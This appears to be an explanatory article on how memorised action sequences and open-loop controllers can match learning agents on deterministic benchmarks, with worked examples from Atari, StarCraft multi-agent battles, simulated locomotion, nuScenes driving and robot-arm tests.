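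The proof starts with a random walk in one maze. On average, the walk takes at most dn moves to go from one end of a given passage to the other and back. Some set of n − 1 passages links all the rooms, and a tour that uses each of these passages once in each direction visits every room. A random walk therefore visits every room within dn² moves on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it has missed a room after 2dn² moves is at most 1/2.

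The bound holds from any starting room, so it applies to each successive block of 2dn² moves. After t blocks, the chance that the walker has still missed a room is at most 1/2ᵗ.

A maze has dn exits, each leading to one of n rooms, so there are at most nᵈⁿ⁺¹ combinations of maze and starting room. By the union bound, the chance that a random sequence fails in at least one of them is no more than the sum of its chances of failing in each, which is at most nᵈⁿ⁺¹/2ᵗ. This is below 1 once t is larger than (dn + 1) log₂ n, so some sequence of length roughly 2d²n³ log₂ n must work in every combination.

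For 100 rooms with four exits each, that comes to about 213 million moves, or nearly seven years at one per second. Ten more blocks add only 800,000 moves and cut the chance of failure below 1 in 1,000. At that length, more than 99.9% of all sequences are universal, so there is no need to search for a good one. Visiting every room of a reversible maze is therefore evidence of navigation skill only if the agent does it quickly.

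The result depends on being able to go back the way one came. In the corridor where each error leads back to the start, suppose the correct direction at each step is unknown. If the corridor is ten steps long, a list of moves that works for every possible version must contain all 1,024 sequences of ten directions, so it has to be at least 1,033 moves long. For 20 steps, the minimum is over a million.

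### Must pi contain a winning run?

PC Gamer's article repeats the common but unproven belief that every possible sequence of digits occurs somewhere in pi, including several that would win the game. Mathematicians call a number disjunctive if its digits contain every finite sequence in every base. Almost all real numbers are disjunctive, and most mathematicians expect pi to be one of them.

Hedges shows that in a deterministic game with finitely many states, where winning always remains possible, a single list of presses wins from every state. The list begins with presses that win from the first state. If the game was in the second state instead, those presses leave it in some state from which further presses win, so the list continues with those. Repeating this for every state produces a list that wins wherever the game starts. The digits of a disjunctive number contain this list, so they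 win the game whatever state the earlier digits have left it in.

The argument requires that the player can never get permanently stuck, which is doubtful for some Pokémon games. One of Bradshaw's readers describes a battle in the first generation of games that the player has only about a 1 in 6.8 × 10⁴⁹ chance of escaping. That battle still meets the requirement because escape is possible, but a true dead end would not.

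Even if pi is disjunctive, the winning run may lie extremely far into its digits. Hedges estimates that a guaranteed win could take around 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ presses, but the calculation treats the eight million bits in a one-megabyte save file as eight million game states. Those bits can take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different values, so the guarantee is much weaker than the estimate suggests. Even a particular list of 20 direction presses turns up only about once in 10²⁰ random digits, or around once every three trillion years at one digit per second.

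Someone who looked up the list's position in pi and started there would be supplying the solution themselves. That position would typically be a number of about 20 digits, so stating it takes as much information as writing out the 20 presses.

### Picking the best of many sequences

Someone who tries many sequences and keeps the best also supplies information. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

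1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A random list of keys opens all ten doors with probability 1/1024. The chance that at least one list succeeds is 62% with 1,000 tries and 99% with 4,714. A successful list is a fixed sequence chosen without using the signs, so it would almost certainly fail in a new episode with redrawn signs. An observer who saw only the successful run might think the agent had read them.

The pi stream avoided this problem by fixing one constant and one mapping before the game began. Even with the number of digits per button unchanged, there are 453,600 ways to assign the ten digits to the seven buttons, and each produces a different run. A streamer who tried them all and broadcast only the best would have added up to 18.8 bits of information about the game. Also choosing among other constants or later starting points in pi would raise that limit.

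Restarts have the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude's first Pokémon run in 2025 ended after its notes had filled up with false beliefs and the stream's administrator had polled viewers on whether to reset the game. Counting only the best run somewhat overstates the model's competence. But if each run has a tiny chance p of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in k runs is about kp. A handful of restarts therefore can't explain a finished game if the chance per run is one in a billion, though it easily can if the chance is one in five.

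## When does a memorised sequence beat an agent that learns?

A list of moves that succeeds once by luck will succeed again only if the same situation comes back. Bellemare and colleagues' Atari platform originally guaranteed this, because every game began in the same state and involved no chance. A program that searched for good lists of moves could therefore outscore agents that had learned to respond to the screen. Adding a little randomness to the controls removes almost all of the program's advantage. Researchers later found the same weakness in a popular StarCraft test for teams of learning agents.

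### Why some fixed list is optimal in a deterministic game

In a deterministic environment that always starts in the same state, a memorised sequence of actions can match the score of the best closed-loop policy without using any observations. Replaying the actions the policy took in one episode reproduces that episode, because each action leads to the same next state as before. If the policy makes some choices at random, its average score is an average over the sequences it might produce, and at least one of those sequences must score at least as high as the average.

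The argument also applies to teams. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) point out in *SMACv2* that a team in a deterministic environment can play optimally even if each member knows only its own identity and the time step.

Atari games meet both conditions when a program plays them. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that the console had no source of randomness. Game programmers used pseudorandom number generators that started from a fixed value and advanced with every frame, including those of the title screen. People take an unpredictable time to start playing, which was enough to make each game different, but a program can start on the same frame every time.

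A good list of actions is guaranteed to exist, but finding it may be impossible in practice. A five-minute Atari episode has 18,000 frames, so a player that chooses one of 18 actions every five frames makes 3,600 choices. That gives about 10⁴⁵¹⁹ possible lists, so a search program needs a way to focus on the promising ones.

### The Brute

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, a program that stores all the episodes it has played in a tree. Each node of the tree is a history, the complete record of actions and observations since the start of the episode, and each branch is an action the program has tried at that point. One try per action is enough at each node, because the same action after the same history always has the same result.

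For each action a after each history h, the program keeps the best total score it has found from there to the end of the episode:

q(h, a) = r + the highest q(h′, b) over all actions b,

where r is the immediate reward and h′ is the history that results. Untried actions count as minus infinity. When an episode ends, the program works backwards from the last move to the first and updates these values. In the next episode, it takes the action with the highest value at each step, which amounts to replaying its best episode so far. At each step there is also a small chance that it takes a random action instead, and this chance shrinks as the program passes through the same history more often.

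Suppose the correct keys for three of the doors with fixed signs are left, right, left, and each opened door earns a point. The Brute starts with random choices, say left, left, right, and opens only the first door. Its tree gives the opening move "left" a value of 1. In the next episode, it repeats "left" but randomly switches to "right" at the second door, which opens. It has never been in this situation before, so it picks the third key at random. If it picks "left", the third door opens too. Working backwards, the program then gives the last move a value of 1, the second a value of 2 and the first a value of 3. From then on, it replays left, right, left.

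A random change usually takes the Brute into unexplored territory, where all actions have the same value, minus infinity, so it chooses among them at random until the episode ends. It is in effect a random policy that records everything and keeps any stretch of random play that improves on its best score.

Bellemare and colleagues briefly introduced this crude method in a 2015 summary of their Atari work, where it outscored the best learning method in 45 of 55 games. The scores listed for the best learning method match those of the SARSA(λ) agents in the original study, except in three games, where they match those of the trivial players. The comparison therefore probably doesn't include DQN, a deep-learning agent published in 2015 that reached human-level scores in many Atari games.

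Machado and colleagues later compared the Brute with DQN directly, using a different protocol. They also included an improved SARSA(λ) with more detailed hand-designed information about the objects on the screen. In each run, a program played for 50 million frames, or about 2,800 full-length episodes, and its score was the average over the last 100 episodes. These scores were then averaged over 24 runs for the Brute and SARSA(λ), and five for DQN.

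| Game (deterministic) | The Brute | SARSA(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, but it came last in the other three games. One of these was Freeway, even though a player that always takes the same action can score 21 there. The Brute probably failed in Freeway because it relies on random play to find its first points, and random play scores almost nothing in that game.

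A memorised sequence beats a learning agent when the environment repeats exactly and the search for a sequence goes better than the search for a policy. A low score for the Brute therefore doesn't mean that a game requires feedback. In deterministic Freeway, sequences that score at least 32 exist, because anyone could make one by recording one of DQN's better episodes, but the Brute didn't find one.

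### Sticky actions

To separate memorised lists from policies that respond to the screen, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At every frame, the game either carries out the action the agent has chosen or repeats the action it carried out on the previous frame. If a is the agent's choice at time t, the action Aₜ that the game carries out is

- Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς
- Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

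The parameter ς is the stickiness, which they set to 0.25.

With this setting, a new action starts on time in 75% of cases, and the average delay is a third of a frame. Each choice in these experiments lasted five frames, so a new action had no effect only if the game repeated the old one for all five, which happens in about 1 in 1,000 changes of action. An agent that responds to the screen can correct the resulting small errors at its next choice, but with a fixed list of actions they accumulate. The chance that 100 consecutive changes of action all start on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

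All three programs then trained from scratch with sticky actions. The percentages show the change from the deterministic scores.

| Game (sticky actions) | The Brute | SARSA(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 308 (−96%) | 3,411 (−18%) | 3,123 (−11%) |
| Space Invaders | 148 (−90%) | 583 (−19%) | 687 (+2%) |
| Seaquest | 81 (−87%) | 1,204 (−10%) | 1,431 (+2%) |
| Beam Rider | 428 (−62%) | 1,851 (−12%) | 4,552 (−3%) |
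| Freeway | 0.0 (−100%) | 31.8 (−1%) | 31.6 (−2%) |

With sticky actions, the Brute fell from first place to last in Asterix and Space Invaders. It had trained with sticky actions too, so its way of learning had failed, not just a sequence memorised without them. The same actions now led to a different history almost every time, so the program rarely got back to a promising point to improve on it.

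The Brute's new scores are close to those of random play. The random player in the original Atari study scored 288 in Asterix, 108 in Seaquest and zero in Freeway. That player chose a new action on every frame instead of every fifth, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that almost all of the Brute's score depended on exact repetition.

With sticky actions, SARSA(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score in two games. Sticky actions make the controls slightly worse for every agent, so a loss of this size isn't good evidence of memorisation. The Brute's losses are too large for worse controls to explain, especially as DQN lost little under the same conditions.

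Other kinds of noise can do more damage to a skilled player than sticky actions. In Q\*bert, the player hops on a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. If the game occasionally replaces the chosen action with a random one, a single replacement near the edge can be fatal. With sticky actions, a player approaching the edge can switch to doing nothing a few frames early, and the old action will very probably have stopped by the time it matters. This would not work if the game delayed each new action by a random time, because the old action would continue until the delay was over.

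Sticky actions expose memorised sequences, but they don't change the scores of null agents or constant policies. As Hausknecht and Stone note, repeating the previous action has no effect on a policy that always chooses the same one. In Tennis, a player can still score zero by never serving, while DQN averaged −23.9 even after 200 million frames of training with sticky actions. An evaluation therefore needs both sticky actions and the simple baselines.

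### Why a random start is not enough

Some Atari researchers had tried a milder remedy, varying the start of the game and leaving the rest deterministic. In one version, the episode begins with a random number of no-ops, steps on which the agent does nothing. In another, it begins from a random position in a recorded human game.

These methods defeat a program that plays a single list, but a program can store one list for each start. If there are 30 possible starts, it needs 30 lists and must observe enough of the opening to identify the start. The Brute can do this without any changes, because its histories include observations and different openings lead to different branches of its tree. It needs more practice to search each branch separately, but everything after the opening is as predictable as before. Machado and colleagues conclude that methods like the Brute still perform well with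 either kind of random start, and add that in Freeway the no-ops don't affect the game at all.

With the ten doors, this would be like choosing the signs for each episode from 30 fixed layouts. A program could read the first few signs, identify the layout and play back the rest of the list.

Starting positions taken from human games also make scores from different starts impossible to compare. A player can score up to 21 points in a full game of Pong, for example, but not from a position late in the game.

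### Evolved networks that memorised their games

The Brute's designers built it to exploit determinism, but ordinary learning methods can end up exploiting it too. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) used HyperNEAT and other methods to evolve neural networks that played 61 Atari games. They repeatedly varied a population of networks and kept those that scored well. Hausknecht and Stone later tested two kinds of agent from this work. The memorising agent had evolved on fully deterministic games, and the randomised agent on the same games with a random action substituted 0.5% of the time.

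The randomised agent scored lower in deterministic games. Hausknecht and Stone then added three kinds of disturbance, testing each agent once on every game:

- With up to 499 no-ops at the start, the memorising agent's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. The randomised agent also did much worse.
- With occasional random actions, the memorising agent's scores dropped sharply, even at a rate of one action in 200.
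- With occasional repeats of the previous action, the memorising agent suffered just as much, but the randomised agent was hardly affected.

The third disturbance, which is essentially the same as sticky actions, best distinguishes between the two agents. The no-ops distinguish less well because they lower both agents' scores. An agent that responds to observations may also do badly from an unfamiliar position, so a drop in score after a random start is weak evidence of memorisation.

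The no-ops hurt the memorising agent because it had practised from one start and met the others only in the test. The Brute can cope with them, since it would practise from all the starts. Random starts are therefore useful for testing a finished agent, but they don't prevent memorisation if the agent also trains with them.

The memorising agent had access to the game state throughout, so access to observations does not show that a policy uses them. If the game is deterministic and agents are selected only by score, a network that ignores its input can do as well as one that responds to it. Evaluators can tell the two apart only with a perturbation test, which reruns the game with small changes. However, an agent trained to be robust to such changes may score lower than a memorised action sequence on the original deterministic test.

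### Fighting StarCraft battles by the clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit in one army and sees only that unit's surroundings, while the game's built-in AI controls the opposing army. Winning seems to require a lot of coordination, such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time or luring enemies into a chase. Researchers widely used SMAC to compare methods for training cooperative agents, and the best methods won almost every battle. However, each battle always started with the same units in the same positions.

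To find out whether agents needed their observations, Ellis and colleagues trained them with and without observations, using two leading methods, MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop version received the usual observations and the time step, while the open-loop version received only the agent's identity and the time step. In both versions, the training algorithm could use the full state of the battle, as is normal for these methods, but the finished open-loop policies had to fight without it. Open-loop QMIX was trained only on the battles that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

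| Result of the open-loop policies | Battles |
|---|---|
| MAPPO wins as often as with observations | bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 2s3z |
| High win rates, but well below those with observations | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| QMIX does well | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| Neither method learns a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

The names mostly list the units, so 3s5z is a battle in which each side has three stalkers and five zealots. The two sides are equally strong in all four battles in the first row, while the enemy has more units in all four in the last row. In "corridor", for example, six zealots have to hold a narrow passage against 24 zerglings. A smaller army probably has less room for error, so reacting to small differences between episodes matters more. But open-loop policies also did well in 2c_vs_64zg, where two units face 64, so being outnumbered doesn't always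 make feedback necessary.

A winning fixed sequence may exist even for the four failures, because training may have missed it, as the Brute missed the good lists in Freeway. MAPPO's open-loop version learned nothing in 2c_vs_64zg, while QMIX's did well. The successes are firmer evidence, but SMAC normally gives each agent a list of available actions, which reveals which enemies are within shooting range. If the open-loop policies kept this information, they had a small amount of feedback.

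A team that can win by choosing actions from the timestep alone also doesn't need to exchange information. Each agent can follow its own part of a prearranged plan, whatever part of the battlefield it sees. A high win rate in these battles is therefore weak evidence that agents with limited views can cooperate, which is the ability SMAC was meant to test.

In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues measured how far QMIX's estimates depend on what is happening in the battle. QMIX learns to estimate how much reward the team will collect if its members take a given combination of actions. The researchers trained another model to reproduce these estimates with some or all of the information about the battle blanked out. When the model received only the time step, its typical error was between 5% and 10% of the average estimate for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. The error was not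 much smaller when the model received all the information.

These results fit the open-loop win rates, but they are weaker evidence. An estimate of how well a battle will go can be accurate to within 10% and still be useless for choosing between two actions whose results differ by less than that. The model also learned from a trained team's battles, which tend to follow a similar course, so the time step predicts them better than it would predict battles in general.

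### Random teams and positions in SMACv2

SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement for SMAC, draws the units on each side at random before every episode. It also randomises the starting positions, so the enemy sometimes mirrors the positions of the learners' army and sometimes surrounds it. Units have more realistic sight and attack ranges, which makes the unit types differ more.

An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy in any of the new battles, even those that QMIX and the normal MAPPO often won. In the blanking experiment, removing all the information raised the relative error by at most 0.07 in any battle tested in the original SMAC, but by at least 0.12 in SMACv2.

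SMACv2 randomises only the setup of the battle, yet random starts were not enough to stop the Brute in Atari. One difference is that a program can practise many times from each of a few dozen Atari openings, whereas in SMACv2 it will almost never see the same combination of units and positions twice, so storing more sequences doesn't help much.

The policies in the open-loop test couldn't see even the initial setup. A policy that observed the battlefield once and then followed a fixed plan might do much better. The blanking experiment provides some evidence against this. Enemy health was the most important single piece of information in SMACv2, and it remained important throughout the episode. Health changes during the battle, so an observation at the start would not provide its later values.

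The learning methods also did much worse in SMACv2, winning roughly half of the battles between equal armies and very few of those in which 20 units faced 23. Being unable to rely on a memorised sequence does not explain the whole drop, because commanding many different armies is harder to learn than commanding one, even for an agent that always uses its observations.

### Randomness does not always make observations useful

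A fixed sequence can also be optimal in an environment that involves chance. One example is Dec-Tiger, a small standard problem. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) uses it to test training methods. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one of them at random. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen. Each time an agent listens, the team loses 1 point, and the agent identifies the correct door 85% of the time. If both agents open the safe door, the team gains 20 points. If both open the tiger's door, it loses 50, and if they open different doors, it loses 100.

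Suppose the agents have two steps and both listen first. If each then opens the door that it believes to be safe, both are right 72.25% of the time and both are wrong 2.25% of the time, and they open different doors in the remaining 25.5% of cases. The average result is

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 ≈ −12.2.

Listening again loses only 2 points and is optimal, so the best plan is to listen twice whatever happens, for a total score of −4. This plan is a fixed sequence, even though chance determines both the tiger's position and what the agents hear.

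If the agents could pool what they heard, they could open a door only when their observations agreed and listen again otherwise. Their average total would be about 10.8. The value of feedback, meaning the best score with observations minus the best score without them, is zero when the agents can't communicate and 14.8 when they can. Adding randomness to a test removes the guarantee that some fixed sequence is optimal, but an evaluator still has to run an open-loop policy to find out whether observations improve the score.

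### What researchers use now

*OCAtari* (2023) describes Atari games as the most common environments for testing reinforcement learning. Machado and colleagues recommended a stickiness of 0.25 for training and testing, and published scores for DQN and SARSA(λ) on 60 games with this setting. According to the journal version of their paper, *Revisiting the ALE* (2018), the platform now has sticky actions built in. Stickiness remains adjustable, however, so readers need to check the setting before comparing Atari scores or taking a score as evidence that an agent responds to the screen.

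Multi-agent researchers were slower to move away from the deterministic test. In 2023, the year after Ellis and colleagues published their results, Phan and colleagues still called SMAC the de facto standard. Phan and colleagues proposed another replacement, MessySMAC, which adds errors to what the agents observe and varies the starting states more. Their training method did about as well as established ones on the original SMAC and better on MessySMAC. This suggests that a deterministic test can hide real differences between methods, though independent confirmation would be valuable because they designed both the method and the test.

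The clearest demonstrations of memorisation come from Atari and SMAC, but some newer tests also reuse episodes. Berseth's Agentick, for example, runs the same episodes for every submission, so a program that had trained on them could recognise each one and replay a stored list of actions. Keeping the episodes out of training prevents this, because agents then meet them for the first time in the test.

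## How do controllers that ignore the scene fare in robotics and driving?

Controllers that ignore their surroundings can walk in simulation and can match camera-based planners when researchers grade driving against recordings. Tests of robot arms show a related problem. Leading models receive camera images but often move as if they were replaying their training.

### Walking to a fixed rhythm

Walking across a flat, clear floor takes much the same commands at every stride, so a robot can walk a long way by repeating a short pattern. This works best if small stumbles die out by themselves. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024) note in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed list of actions can work for a long time in a stable system with small disturbances. Such a list generally can't keep a pole balanced on its end, because every small error grows until something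 corrects it.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how far rhythm alone can get. They gave each joint i an oscillator, which sets the position the joint should have at time t:

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ is its centre, and φᵢ shifts the joint's timing relative to the others. The phase θᵢ advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two rates. The equation does not use anything the robot senses, so a program could compute every position in advance.

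The whole policy has about a dozen adjustable numbers, compared with thousands in a typical neural network. For Swimmer, a simulated body with two joints, two numbers are enough. Both joints oscillate 0.62 times per second, and one is shifted from the other by 0.95 of a cycle. A search program found values like these by testing them in the simulator. The result is therefore a memorised sequence, but its compactness is good evidence that the task has a simple solution.

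The robot does use some feedback, because a standard controller reads the joint's current angle and speed to turn each target position into a motor torque. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually accept position commands.

They compared the oscillators with three deep reinforcement-learning methods (SAC, PPO and DDPG) on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each score is an average over ten training runs of a million steps, except in the second column, where the search had three times as many.

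| Task | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget | SAC | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 4,514 | 796 | 265 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 240 | 334 | 25 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 2,500 | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 |

The oscillators beat all three methods in Swimmer and roughly keep up with PPO overall. SAC is far ahead in the other four tasks. (PPO's results for Hopper and Walker are identical down to the margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

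Some of the points in Ant, Hopper and Walker come from a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen over. In the standard settings the bonus is one point per step, so an ant that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 1,000. The oscillators' 1,235 is not much better, and PPO and DDPG did worse. Raffin and colleagues' normalised scores hide this because they set zero at a random policy's score. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such bonus, so the oscillators' scores there are better evidence of movement.

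SAC's lead over the oscillators may be due in good part to the simple shape of the oscillators' movements, and not only to SAC's use of feedback. The oscillators move each joint in a sine wave, which is only one kind of open-loop policy. Eberhard and colleagues optimised every action of a fixed sequence separately. Over episodes of 100 steps, their sequences scored about as well as SAC in both Ant and HalfCheetah, even though the starting position varied slightly.

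### Broken sensors and a real robot

Raffin and colleagues then disturbed one of the sensor readings that the trained agents received. They added random noise to it or fixed it at either zero or a large constant. SAC's scores fell quickly, PPO's fell less, and the oscillators' didn't change.

Noise on the sensor couldn't affect the oscillators, because they never received its reading. A version of SAC trained with noise on the same sensor learned to disregard the reading and still scored well, so the original SAC had come to depend on a signal it didn't need. When the researchers instead pushed the robots in random directions, about 50 times per episode, the oscillators' scores fell too.

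They also trained both kinds of controller in simulation for a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints, and then ran them on the real machine:

| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

On the real robot, the oscillators kept about two thirds of their simulated speed and walked at 0.36 m/s, the fastest walk recorded for this robot. SAC almost stopped moving. It had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator, which didn't model motor dynamics, but could damage real motors.

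This is good evidence for smooth movements but little evidence about whether feedback is useful, because a policy can respond to sensors and still move smoothly. The researchers also deliberately avoided varying the simulation during training, which is the usual way to teach a policy to cope with differences.

### Noise in place of observations

An earlier experiment had already raised doubts about these tasks. In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) trained agents on versions of Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer with only camera images as observations. Replacing the simulated floor with videos of traffic hardly changed the scores. The researchers suspected that the agents weren't using the images, so they trained new agents on random noise instead of images. With two learning methods, PPO and A2C, these agents learned policies about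 as good as those of agents trained on images.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agents were solving the tasks open-loop. The policies trained on noise must have been even simpler, because their networks had no memory or clock. They couldn't tell one time step from another or keep up a rhythm, and could learn only how often to choose each action.

This means either that observations hardly matter in these tasks or that the agents given images had learned very little from them. Later scores favour the second explanation for some tasks. In HalfCheetah, SAC and DDPG scored more than 10,000 with direct readings of the joints, while the oscillators reached 4,003 even with the triple budget. The noise experiment is therefore strong evidence that those agents made little use of vision, but weaker evidence that vision doesn't help in these tasks.

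The same researchers also put noise or video in the background of Atari games. Performance dropped much more in many of those games, and in some the agents failed completely with the video backgrounds.

### Fifteen steps, then blind

In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) trained agents normally on eight simulated control tasks, then tested them with observations for only the first 15 actions of an episode. After that, a program continued the sequence using only the earlier actions. In the cheetah-running task, an episode has 250 decisions, so the agent acted without observations for 94% of them.

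One of the programs, a neural network trained to predict the agent's actions, generally collected the most reward. A second program used LZ4, a file compression method that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. At each step, it favoured actions that LZ4 could store in less space, which in practice means actions that continue a repetition.

LZ4 contains no information about legs or running, but it came close to the trained network in the cheetah and walker tasks. Fifteen actions from a competent agent were enough to start a rhythm, and continuing that rhythm earned much of the reward. Those 15 actions depended on observations, so the whole policy is open-loop only in the looser sense. When a simulated fish had to swim to a target, the trained network did worse than random actions after 15 observed steps but better after 25.

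### Linear policies found by random search

A controller can also be simple and still respond to its sensors. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used linear policies, in which every motor command is a weighted sum of the current sensor readings. If x is the list of readings and M is a table of weights, the action is Mx. Their search for good weights works as follows:

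1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Draw a random change δ to the weights, run one episode with M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and record the total rewards r₊ and r₋. Repeat this for several random changes.
3. Add to M an average of the changes, each multiplied by its r₊ − r₋, so that the weights move towards the changes that helped.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The full method adds refinements such as rescaling the sensor readings so that they all vary by similar amounts. It needed 1,973 episodes to reach a set score in Hopper, compared with 10,000 for TRPO, a popular deep-learning method. In Walker it needed more episodes than TRPO, 24,000 compared with 14,250. On Humanoid, which researchers considered one of the hardest of these tasks, it found linear policies that averaged over 11,500 points, the highest score in the literature at the time.

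The method was less reliable than these figures suggest. Across 100 training runs per task, it succeeded about 70% of the time, but only 20% in Walker. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht argues that the benchmarks seem to reward exploiting approximations in the simulator more than learning a reasonable way to walk.

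Standing still also scores well on Humanoid. The robot gets five points for every step on which it stays up, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Other researchers had counted the task as solved at 2,500 points in one case, which standing still would pass, and at 5,280 in another. Mania and colleagues note that a robot that stands still and falls forward at the end scores more than 5,000. They set their own threshold at 6,000.

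These linear policies show that the tasks don't require a deep network, but they use sensor readings at every step, so they don't show that the tasks can be solved without observations. Raffin and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of how much the sensors helped. Linear random search scored about the same as the oscillators in Ant and HalfCheetah, twice as much in Hopper and less than a third as much in Walker.

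### Driving scored against recordings

Many researchers have tested driving planners on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short recordings from cars that people drove in Boston and Singapore. At each moment, the planner receives sensor data and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. One score is the average distance between this path and the one the human driver took. Another is the collision rate, which is how often a car on the predicted path would overlap with a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

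Driving researchers call this open-loop evaluation, because the planner's decisions never affect what happens next. The term describes the test rather than the policy, so the planner may still use every camera on the car.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained without camera images or laser scans. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based system. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% compared with 0.19%, but the difference was only two or three cases out of 4,819.

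The command reveals part of the answer, because it is derived from whether the car in the recording moves more than two metres to either side in the next three seconds. Most of the camera-based systems in the comparison also received the command, and the small network was still only 0.35 metres off without it.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a version that didn't receive the past path. It also added an even simpler baseline, which continues straight ahead at the current speed, and a new measure of how often the predicted path hits the edge of the road.

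| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Road-edge hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD without the car's own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could not detect any objects, but the average error of its planned paths rose by only nine centimetres. When they kept the images but set the speed input to show the car standing still, the average error rose to 6.16 metres. VAD evidently relied much more on the car's speed than on its cameras. Without information about the car's motion, UniAD planned paths that were farther from the human path than those of the program that always drives straight on.

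This is partly because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually right. Cameras matter more in turns. Li and colleagues built a simple camera-based planner, then also trained it to recognise the road layout. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns make up only about 13% of the test, so the average collision rate rose.

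The road-edge measure reveals a weakness of the planners without cameras, but a trivial program can exploit it too by keeping the car still, because a stationary car can't leave the road. VAD's rate of road-edge hits halved to 1.23% when its input indicated that the car was stationary.

### Why a reactive simulator is a different test

The car's recorded speed also contains information about the scene, so the small network benefits from what the human driver saw without receiving any images. If the driver saw a red light and began to brake, the network's input shows the car slowing, and the network only has to continue the slowing.

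In a simulator that reacts, the car goes where the planner sends it. Its speed and position result from the planner's own earlier decisions, so a network without cameras can't infer the red light from them. Small errors also add up. Suppose a planner drifts sideways by 10 centimetres per second. Against a recording, it is 10, 20 and 30 centimetres off after one, two and three seconds, an average of 0.2 metres, which would beat every planner in the table. The test then puts the car back on the human's path for the next prediction. Without these resets, the car would end up two metres to the side after the 20 seconds of a nuScenes scene.

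Li and colleagues point out that realistic sensor data and realistic behaviour by other drivers are unsolved problems in simulation, so a good score in a simulator may not carry over to the road. But in a simulator, unlike in a recording, a planner's mistakes change the situations it faces next.

### Robot arms that reach for missing objects

A vision-language-action model uses camera images and a written instruction to control a robot. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and leading models succeed more than 90% of the time. However, the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in starting positions, and those shifts are too small to see.

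*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) modified the tasks by altering the colour, texture or size of objects, moving objects, rewording instructions, changing the goal, and varying the background and lighting. It then tested the models OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5 with 50 episodes per task.

Moving objects and changing the goal reduced success the most, from over 90% to as low as 0%. On one group of tasks, pi0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time after objects had moved, while OpenVLA and pi0 always failed. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and pi0 once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and for pi0.5 at roughly 0.4 units. New colours, wording and backgrounds had smaller effects, which varied between models.

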